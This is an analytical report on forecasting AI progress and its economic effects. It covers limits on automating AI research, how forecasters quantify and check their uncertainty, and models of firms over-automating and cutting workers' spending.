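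Past efficiency gains depended heavily on larger training runs. Tadepalli reports an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help only as training runs get larger contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, did not depend on scale. If that pattern continued with a fixed supply of chips, progress could slow almost to a stop.

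Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on small training runs. A company short of chips might look for them and find some. Such a search seems likely to help, but the historical record cannot show how much.

Data may be the tightest constraint outside mathematics and programming. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, there will probably be too little new internet text after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of AI progress. Models need less of this text in mathematics and programming, where they can learn from their own attempts when a computer checks them. Improvements to AI itself are often easy to check this way too. In biology, a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, and better algorithms cannot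 shorten the time cells take to grow.

### Can a million agents share the work?

Doubling all of a factory's inputs should at least double its output, because the extra inputs can be used to build and run a second factory. A research team that doubles in size may gain much less, because repeating a discovery adds nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid duplicating each other's efforts and combine their results.

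Standard growth models allow for some duplicated research effort, but they still assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test the changes in order. Existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

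Better tools raise that limit. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at the same time. What happens after automation depends on how quickly such tools improve:

| How quickly the ability to divide research improves | Result, if the loop would otherwise accelerate |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The usual explosion |
| Faster than technology as a whole, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
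| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's logs immediately. Trammell expects this to give a large one-off gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the thousandth copy may catch little that the first hundred missed. Future training could make the copies more varied.

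An experiment that METR published in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test so far. Its agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars in a run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for every 1% gain and kept finding improvements. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and the experiment measured spending rather than the number of agents working at once. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, which would show directly where extra agents stop helping.

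### How growth spurts end

A feedback loop with a strength above one today may still weaken, because AI will probably improve some parts of model development much faster than others, and the slow parts will then make up most of the cost.

Suppose training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces total compute from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A further tenfold improvement reduces total compute only to 50.5. At the start, a 1% gain in that process raised overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after both improvements it adds only 0.01%. The feedback loop has therefore almost disappeared, even though the AI is still as good at improving that process.

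Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed, so a few months of rapid gains in such programs would be poor evidence of lasting acceleration. Gains in how models learn would be better evidence, because past improvements there have reached several orders of magnitude.

Progress can also stay narrow, because the AI research loop only requires models to get better at AI research. Models might become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, but improve much more slowly at running a school or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A forecaster who measured progress on coding benchmarks and applied the same rate to the whole economy would greatly overestimate AI's effect on jobs.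 But a narrow system might still discover how models can learn new kinds of work from far fewer examples, and the acceleration would then spread.

### How long does each round take?

The elasticity test leaves out the time an improvement takes to contribute to the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

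In an old thought experiment, AI researchers repeatedly double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, by which time the researchers are infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because of the time needed to train a model. After four years there have been only five doublings, so speed has risen 32-fold. From then on it grows at a constant rate, doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year.

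Ord disagrees with Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Infinite growth requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens each round, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can partly get round this by improving an existing model after its main training run, but probably not without limit.

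The difference matters less than it may seem for forecasts of the next few years, since 16-fold growth a year would be transformative anyway. It matters more when extrapolating from early data. Monthly growth that rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30% would be very fast, but it would not by itself show that a singularity was coming.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic has reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also reports that AI completed about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26% in August.

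The 26% is the more informative number. To produce such figures, Anthropic divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings.

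Even if AI really can do 26% of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that it makes research at most 2.2 times faster, however cheap it is. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported some months earlier. The formula ignores the help AI gives people with the other 74%, so the actual gain could be larger. Still, the gap is another reason to doubt that the fourfold figure describes research as a whole.

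Lines of code are a poor measure of progress in AI research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the company's AI research had sped up nearly as much, it would have made close to eight months of progress at the 2024 pace every month. Agents write longer programs than people do, and much of the extra code may go into experiments that fail.

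*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes OpenAI and Google on how widely they use AI, but not on how much faster it makes them. OpenAI says it uses agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google says it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas.

A company could use AI this widely and still improve its models at the old rate, if ideas are getting harder to find and progress would have slowed without it. A self-sustaining loop must eventually affect how fast models improve, so measurements of capability are a better test than figures for AI use or AI-written code.

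METR's time horizons are the main outside evidence of faster progress. Tadepalli notes that on the set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026, horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. METR's November estimate is shorter still. Faster growth in training compute could explain some of that change, and so could a shift towards the kinds of task that developers train for. Separating out AI's contribution would require companies to publish how much less compute they need each year to train a model of fixed ability, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

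## How do forecasters measure and test their uncertainty?

Forecasters estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying growth in chip spending, computing power per dollar and software efficiency. Each of these rates is uncertain, and the forecast could be further off if their errors tend to go in the same direction.

### Errors that move together

Multiplying growth rates is the same as adding their logs, which makes the errors easier to combine. Suppose each of the three rates has a standard error of 0.3 in logs. The true growth factor then has about a two-in-three chance of being within 1.35 times the estimate, in either direction. If *r* is the correlation between any two of the errors, then:

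*combined standard error = 0.3 × √(3 + 6r)*

| Correlation | Combined error in logs | 95% range after one year | 95% range after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.52 | 2.8 times either way | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 4.2 times | 75 times |
| 1 (move together) | 0.90 | 5.8 times | 200 times |

The last column assumes that the forecaster has misjudged the underlying rates, so the same mistake repeats every year.

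Some positive correlation between these trends is likely, because an investment boom funds more chips, better chip designs and more software research, and a bust would cut all three. But errors can also cancel when an analyst estimates the software gain by dividing a measured price fall by the hardware gain. Overestimating the hardware gain then means underestimating the software gain by the same factor, so their product stays correct. With only a few years of data, nobody can estimate the correlation well, so it is sensible to calculate the forecast range for several possible correlations.

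Feedback loops increase the uncertainty further and make it lopsided. In the growth equations behind the test for self-sustaining acceleration, a loop of strength *s* below one eventually multiplies the growth from outside inputs by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). If forecasters estimate the strength at 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5. If the true strength is 0.4, the multiplier is only about 1.7, and if it is 0.8, the multiplier is 5. An error of 0.2 in the estimate can therefore leave growth a third lower than forecast or twice as high.

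### Simulation and sensitivity analysis

Most models are too complicated for forecasters to calculate the uncertainty with a formula, so they use simulation. They choose a range of plausible values for each input and decide how likely each value is. A computer draws one value for every input, runs the model, records the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 80% of the results is an 80% interval. Davidson's range of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the step from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks came from simulations like these.

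The computer also has to draw the inputs in realistic combinations. If it draws three inputs independently, all three land in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 1,000 runs, compared with once in ten if they always rise and fall together. Independent draws can therefore make a boom look almost impossible.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. Forecasters usually change one input and keep the others fixed, but this can miss most of the uncertainty. Acemoglu's four inputs give a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Using Aghion and Bunel's value for only the share of work exposed to AI raises the gain to 2.0%. Making the same change for only the share worth automating gives 1.4%, for only the cost saving 1.0%, and for only labour's share 0.7%. Replacing all four inputs at once gives 6.8%, more than three times the largest gain from replacing just one.

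### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Simulation deals with parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing what number to put into an equation. A forecaster who thinks the price elasticity of demand for AI is between 0.5 and 1.5 can draw values from that range. Model uncertainty means not knowing whether the equation itself is right. If workers who lose their jobs buy less, but the model has no equation for their spending, no number of runs will show the resulting fall in sales.

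Forecasters can test a model's structure by adding or removing a link and seeing how much the answer changes. Davidson's central estimate fell from 12 years to five when the model included AI speeding up research and the economy. Forecasters can also run several models with different structures. It is often best to report the results separately, because averaging a forecast of steady growth with one of explosive growth may produce a future that is unlikely under both models.

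Sarma and colleagues found little independent checking of the models that shape expectations about AI. They recommend that outsiders challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, a standard that the Anthropic Institute's scenarios do not meet. Their review largely assumes that investment and technical progress will continue. They acknowledge that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could end the current trends, but do not work out what would follow.

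### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. For AI, the condition might be that a model can do a week's programming for less than a programmer's weekly pay. People who disagree about when that will happen can still compare their views on what would follow.

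Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. The forecast also doesn't isolate the condition's effect, because a world where AI reaches the threshold by 2030 probably also has more chips and investment, which would raise growth on their own.

Forecast dates are easy to misread when they assume that the event will happen. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked its panel about artificial general intelligence. The definition required AI to outperform leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times what people would cost. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance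 by 2065.

That does not make 2050 the date with even odds. The overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

A scenario describes a possible future but has no probability attached unless its author assigns one. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Their summary gives no probabilities for these three paths, which are not necessarily equally likely.

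News reports can make a scenario look like a forecast. EconoTimes ran the headline *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*, referring to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The figure matches the $44.4 trillion that Brown charts for the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Clark called the prospect outlandish and tied it to singularity-like conditions, but the headline omits both qualifications.

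### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, combined scenarios, probabilities and conditional forecasts in one survey. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
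- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. They also reminded respondents that regulation or integration problems could delay the use of AI that met this standard.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey sampled 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. It ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026.

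On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, for a combined 61%. The combined chance in the other groups ranged from 55% among superforecasters to 62% among AI experts. Yet the median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year in every group, slightly above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-term forecasts.

Economists expected larger changes if the rapid scenario came true. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists their median forecasts:

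| Measure | 2025 | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth a year | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Economists attributed about half of the projected fall in labour force participation by 2050 to AI, equivalent to some 10 million jobs. They attributed the rest to other causes, such as an ageing population.

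Economists' overall growth forecast doesn't show how uncertain they are about growth if AI progresses rapidly. Their 80% interval for annual growth in 2050 under that scenario runs from 1% to 7%. But they give the scenario only a 14% chance, so raising its growth rate from 3.5% to 7% would add just half a percentage point to the average across all scenarios. Two economists could therefore both forecast 2.5% overall while expecting very different growth under rapid progress.

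Comparing the economists' conditional and unconditional forecasts of labor force participation tests whether their answers are consistent. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports median forecasts for 2050 of 59.2% under slow AI progress, 57% under moderate progress and 55% under rapid progress. Weighting these medians by the probabilities the economists gave each scenario yields 57.6%, close to their unconditional forecast of 58%.

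The median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress is far below the 15.4% in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Part of the gap arises because the extreme scenario specifies that people use AI for 60% of the work it could affect, whereas Karger and colleagues specified only what AI could do. Economists in the FRI survey expected slow adoption, citing the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity.

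### Why forecasters disagree

Because everyone forecast the same scenarios, Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about AI's progress from disagreement about its effects. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they expected different effects from the same progress in AI.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US workers. Only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with more than half of the staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong.

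The studies probably differ partly because they compared different groups. Anthropic's staff and ordinary workers have very different expectations of the technology, while the groups in the FRI survey gave nearly the same chance of moderate or rapid progress. Sacher and colleagues also asked about unemployment, whereas Karger and colleagues studied the economy more broadly. More research on AI's abilities might therefore reduce the disagreement between Anthropic's staff and the public, but it would do less to resolve the one among economists.

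EconoTimes reports another FRI finding, that about 80% of people in each group thought the world would still look much like 2026 at the end of 2030. This is compatible with a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, since AI could become capable of a great deal that few firms use it for. However, the article does not name the groups or give the question's wording. People could also disagree in 2030 about whether the world looks "much like" 2026, so this forecast will be much harder to score than the growth forecasts.

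### Reading an expert panel

A panel's median forecast leaves out both the disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. If the split is even, the full standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of the experts' central estimates alone.

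The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which FRI first presented as a probability. This was an error because an expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario while being almost certain that the majority would not. FRI revised its report after a reader called titotal explained the error, according to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

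Panels usually forecast one quantity at a time, so their forecasts may not fit with other trends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. That is about 17% growth a year, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Both trends can continue only if chips do far more computing per watt or data centres switch capacity from other uses to AI. Otherwise, growth in computing power will slow sharply or the panel's forecast is too low.

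AI systems may soon make it practical to ask hundreds of linked questions and check the answers for consistency. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared improving AI systems with human results from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. For forecasts of AI's impacts, AI's skill at conditional questions matters more, and Alexander lists this as an unresolved challenge.

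### Comparing old forecasts with outcomes

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10^25 operations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, counts this among the essay's successes, and GATE uses almost the same figure for the start of 2025. Training compute was relatively easy to predict because it depends mainly on budgets and chip prices, which had followed fairly steady trends. Most of the essay's political and cultural predictions failed. Employment also depends on politics and company decisions, so predicting compute correctly is weak evidence of skill at predicting employment.

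FRI's panel was too cautious about time horizons. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The main error was probably in one input, the doubling time. The forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. With METR's revised estimate of 3.6 months, the same starting point would give about 7.5 hours by the end of 2026, if 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. Published measurements also lagged behind the technology, as Anthropic was already testing Mythos Preview in April.

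Forecasters can test a method for predicting prices by applying an older trend to later data. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond would have fallen roughly 235-fold over about 18 months from January 2025. It actually fell 725-fold. Here too, the error probably came from an input, the 40-fold rate, since prices fall faster for performance levels that AI has only just reached. A single striking example is weak evidence, however, because writers tend to choose the benchmarks with the largest falls.

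GATE's prediction of $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 was wrong because the model's structure omits skeptical investors whom companies must persuade. Changing the model's assumed rate of progress in chips or software would not have added that constraint.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd was not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, but he found that his own predictions were also too slow.

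Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% for the first year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). One unlikely event does not show that the probability was wrong, but it fits the wider pattern of underestimating AI's abilities.

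Capability forecasts were too low, while an investment forecast was far too high. This suggests that forecasters have trouble predicting what companies will do with AI from what it can do, a problem that better benchmark forecasts alone would not fix.

### How much can the record prove?

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Testing this takes many outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 80% intervals, there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value. AI forecasts are also correlated, so one unexpectedly good model can make many of them wrong together. Ten such forecasts may provide no more evidence than two or three independent ones. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps.

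Revisions provide some evidence before outcomes are known. Forecasters who use all the available information should be about as likely to move their estimates up as down. In surveys a year apart, AI researchers brought forward their median date for machines outperforming people at every task by 13 years, and their date for the full automation of labour by 48 years. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040. A few revisions in one direction could be a response to real surprises, but a long run would mean that forecasters were reacting too slowly.

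Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would require rethinking a forecast. For example, they say that if AI automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise any forecast that relies on slow progress. Anthropic estimates that 26% of its own research and development was automated as of August 2026.

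## Which costs to society does a company's own calculation leave out?

When the price of AI falls, many firms make the same decision at about the same time, so a side effect too small for any one of them to notice can become large in total. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that answering a typical ChatGPT question uses 0.3 watt-hours. At that rate, if a company's staff ask a chatbot a million questions a year, the answers take about as much electricity as an American home uses in ten days. But AI as a whole already draws about as much power as New York state.

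Lost wages add up in the same way. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less, but most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms.

### A firm keeps the saving and shares the loss

Two economists, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, turned this into a formal model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). They imagine a sector of *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A person costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves:

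*s = w − c*

Workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector. If they lose a task, they recover a share η of the lost pay through new jobs, severance or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by:

*ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w*

Competition divides the sector's sales equally among the firms. Automation also gets harder as it spreads, because each further task is more awkward to integrate, and the friction parameter *k* sets how quickly that cost rises. Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task changes by:

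*s × its own automated share − ℓ × the average automated share − (k ÷ 2) × its own automated share²*

A firm's own decision makes up only 1/*N* of the average. If it automates one more task, it gains *s* but loses only ℓ/*N* in sales, and it stops when the rising cost of integration uses up the difference. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of ℓ. This gives:

*share that firms automate = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k*

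*share that is best for them jointly = (s − ℓ) ÷ k*

*over-automation gap = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k*

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1 per task, AI does the same task for 0.30, and the friction parameter is 1. Workers spend half their wages in the sector and recover 30% of the income they lose. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.70 but reduces spending in the sector by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. Because each firm counts only its own share of the loss, it automates 65% of its tasks (0.70 − 0.05), although 35% (0.70 − 0.35) would be most profitable for the firms jointly.

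| | AI costs 0.30 | AI costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that firms automate | 65% | 90% |
| Share that is best for them jointly | 35% | 60% |
| Over-automation gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| Profit gain at the firms' choice, as a share of the original wage bill | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| Profit gain at the joint optimum | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Workers' income at the firms' choice, compared with no automation | 54.5% | 37% |
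| Workers' income at the joint optimum | 75.5% | 58% |

Cheaper AI does not widen the gap in this version, because a larger saving raises both shares equally. Firms in this example still earn slightly more than they would without AI, but less than they could have earned if they had all held back.

Agreeing to automate less would not work, because each firm gains by breaking the agreement. If all seven automate 35% and one then moves to 65%, that firm gains $4.50 for every $100 of its original wage bill, while the other six lose $9 between them. John Ganz points out in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026) that Marx described something similar as coercive competition, in which rivalry forces each firm into choices that damage the market they all depend on.

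Automation rises most with the first few competitors. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms 52.5%, seven firms 65% and a thousand firms almost 70%. Adding the second firm produces half of the largest possible increase over the monopolist's level. With a thousand firms, the loss is harder to see. A firm that automates 70% of its tasks reduces its own sales by about 0.02% of its wage bill, but when all the others do the same, it loses sales equal to 24.5% of its wage bill.

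Falk and Tsoukalas find that if AI produces more per task than a person, better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. A firm can then take customers from its rivals by automating, but when every firm tries this, none gains market share and all have automated further. Suppose AI produces 10% more per task, and other customers' spending in the sector is ten times one firm's original wage bill. Firms then automate about 78% of tasks, while the joint optimum stays at 35%.

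### How well do the assumptions hold up?

In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so lower spending only reduces prices. Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the model's losses by adding up profits and workers' incomes in dollars, which counts the price cut as a loss to firms but not as a gain to buyers. They acknowledge that this understates what people gain when AI raises output.

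Automation can still be wasteful if displaced workers find nothing else to do, because the economy then spends resources on AI to do work that those people could have done. The size of that waste depends on how long they stay idle, which a fall in profits doesn't measure.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend half there, the gap narrows only from 30 to 26 points, because most of that spending also goes to rivals. The true share is probably below half, since owners save some of their profits and spend much of the rest outside the sector, which would leave the gap between 26 and 30 points.

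Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which should push wages down and make automation less attractive. If wages in the example fell by 20%, firms would automate 46% of tasks instead of 65%, and the joint optimum at that wage would be 22%. The gap between what firms automate and the joint optimum would narrow to 24 percentage points, but workers who kept their jobs would earn a fifth less. The wage would have to fall to about 0.32, barely more than the cost of AI, to stop automation altogether.

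Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other sector. If the model counted everything workers buy, the loss per task in the example would rise to 0.70, equal to the saving, and the joint optimum would be no automation. However, a model of the whole economy also has to account for the money firms save, which goes to shareholders, AI companies, chip makers and construction workers, who spend or invest at least some of it. Assuming that this money disappears is reasonable for a single sector but much harder to defend for a country.

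Critics of a similar scenario, in which layoffs and falling demand feed on each other, rely on this point. MacDonell, an economist quoted on the financial website Finviz, says that income from production goes to someone who will probably spend it, and that the US Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if demand weakens. Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that falling prices naturally slow the decline, since people buy more when goods get cheaper. These are good reasons to doubt an endless spiral, but they are weaker objections to Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model has no spiral and already lets prices fall. Even if the central bank keeps total spending steady, a firm that ignores its rivals' lost sales will still automate too much, although the harm would be smaller.

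The formula assumes identical firms, but real firms differ in size, and a large one bears more of the loss it causes. Extended to firms of different sizes, the formula implies that a firm with half the sector's sales would automate 52.5% of tasks, while one with 1% of sales would automate almost 70%. The problem should therefore be worst in industries with many small firms, such as customer support, rather than among the technology giants that get most of the attention.

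The model also assumes that every automated task takes pay away from a worker. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted enterprise AI, driven by the firms that spent most on AI per employee. That is hard to reconcile with AI simply replacing people at those firms. Workers across the economy could still have lost pay, because adopters may have been growing already or may have taken customers from firms that then cut staff. Testing the model would require following whole industries, including the firms that did not adopt AI.

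The 30-point gap is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. The incentive behind it remains under most of these changes, but its size depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers.

### What if displaced workers find better jobs?

If displaced workers recover more than they lost, automation raises spending instead of reducing it. Each firm then keeps only a small part of the benefit it creates for the others, so firms automate too little. Here is the example with different recovery rates:

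| Lost income that workers recover | Share that firms automate | Share that is best for them jointly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% | 43 points |
| 30% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | None |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | −9 points |

The firms' choice barely changes from row to row, while the joint optimum rises from 20% to 80%. The number of tasks firms automate is therefore almost no help in judging whether they automate too many. Displaced workers' earnings a year or two later are a more useful measure. Studies of earlier layoffs found large and lasting earnings losses, and Falk and Tsoukalas see little evidence yet that AI will be different. But those studies mostly followed people who lost their jobs, not people whose jobs changed when AI took over some of their tasks.

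Falk and Tsoukalas treat a basic income as a fixed amount of extra spending that has no effect on the recovery rate. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, objects in his reply, *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, that this assumes the conclusion. He argues that a guaranteed income could raise the recovery rate by helping people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job.

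Santens is right about the assumption, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating their result as a judgment on every design. But Santens' main evidence is that Alaska's yearly payment to residents did not change overall employment and slightly increased part-time work. This suggests the payment did little harm to employment, but it doesn't show that people who lost jobs found better ones. Santens also argues that the harm comes from tying income to jobs, not from automation itself. That fairly describes the model, in which automation does no harm if workers keep their income.

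### Could firms get stuck in either outcome?

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, holding back from automation is a mistake for a firm whatever the other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows that the same lost spending can have a different effect if keeping workers has advantages. The firms in its model are local businesses, such as law practices and design studios, that all already use AI. A firm that keeps its team does better work and charges more, but has to pay salaries even when business is slow. A firm that automates pays an outside AI supplier for each job.

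An invented example shows how a firm's choice to automate depends on what other firms do. Each firm gets $3 million of sales from clients outside the region. A full team costs $1 million a year, and workers spend half their pay at local firms. Sales therefore average $3.5 million per firm if every firm keeps its team and $3 million if every firm automates. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each sales dollar and an automated firm keeps 60 cents.

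| A firm's yearly profit | If the others keep their teams | If the others automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $2.15 million | $1.70 million |
| It automates | $2.10 million | $1.80 million |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so it is stable for all of them to keep their teams or for all of them to automate. They all earn more if everyone keeps a team, but once the teams are gone, no firm can profitably rebuild one alone. Expectations can decide which outcome occurs, because firms that expect the local market to shrink will automate and so help to shrink it.

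This happens only when the two options are closely matched. In the example, outside sales have to be between about $2.8 million and $3.3 million per firm. Below that range every firm automates, and above it every firm keeps its team. The example also assumes that teams earn more, an advantage that would disappear if AI working alone became nearly as good.

Banerjee and Wang find that flexible wages make the trap less likely, but local ownership of firms can make it more likely. Fees for AI leave the region regardless of who owns the firms, and when the owners live locally, each lost dollar also reduces profits they would have spent nearby. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, owners' spending brings a small improvement. Banerjee and Wang's argument fits a city that buys its AI from elsewhere, but it is weaker for the United States as a whole, where the largest suppliers are based.

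Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gives a reason to be careful about predicting the direction of the effect. The model has flexible prices and compares the economy's long-run state at different levels of automation. Consumption falls when AI affects many low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move up, makes existing equipment obsolete and enriches few owners. It rises when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Assuming that AI helps people gain skills instead of hindering them is enough to raise consumption substantially. A rough comparison with US data puts the US near the boundary between the two results, so the evidence does little to settle whether consumption would rise or fall.

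### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms may automate too quickly for reasons other than lost sales. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) starts from the fact that displaced workers need time to move to new work and can't easily borrow in the meantime.

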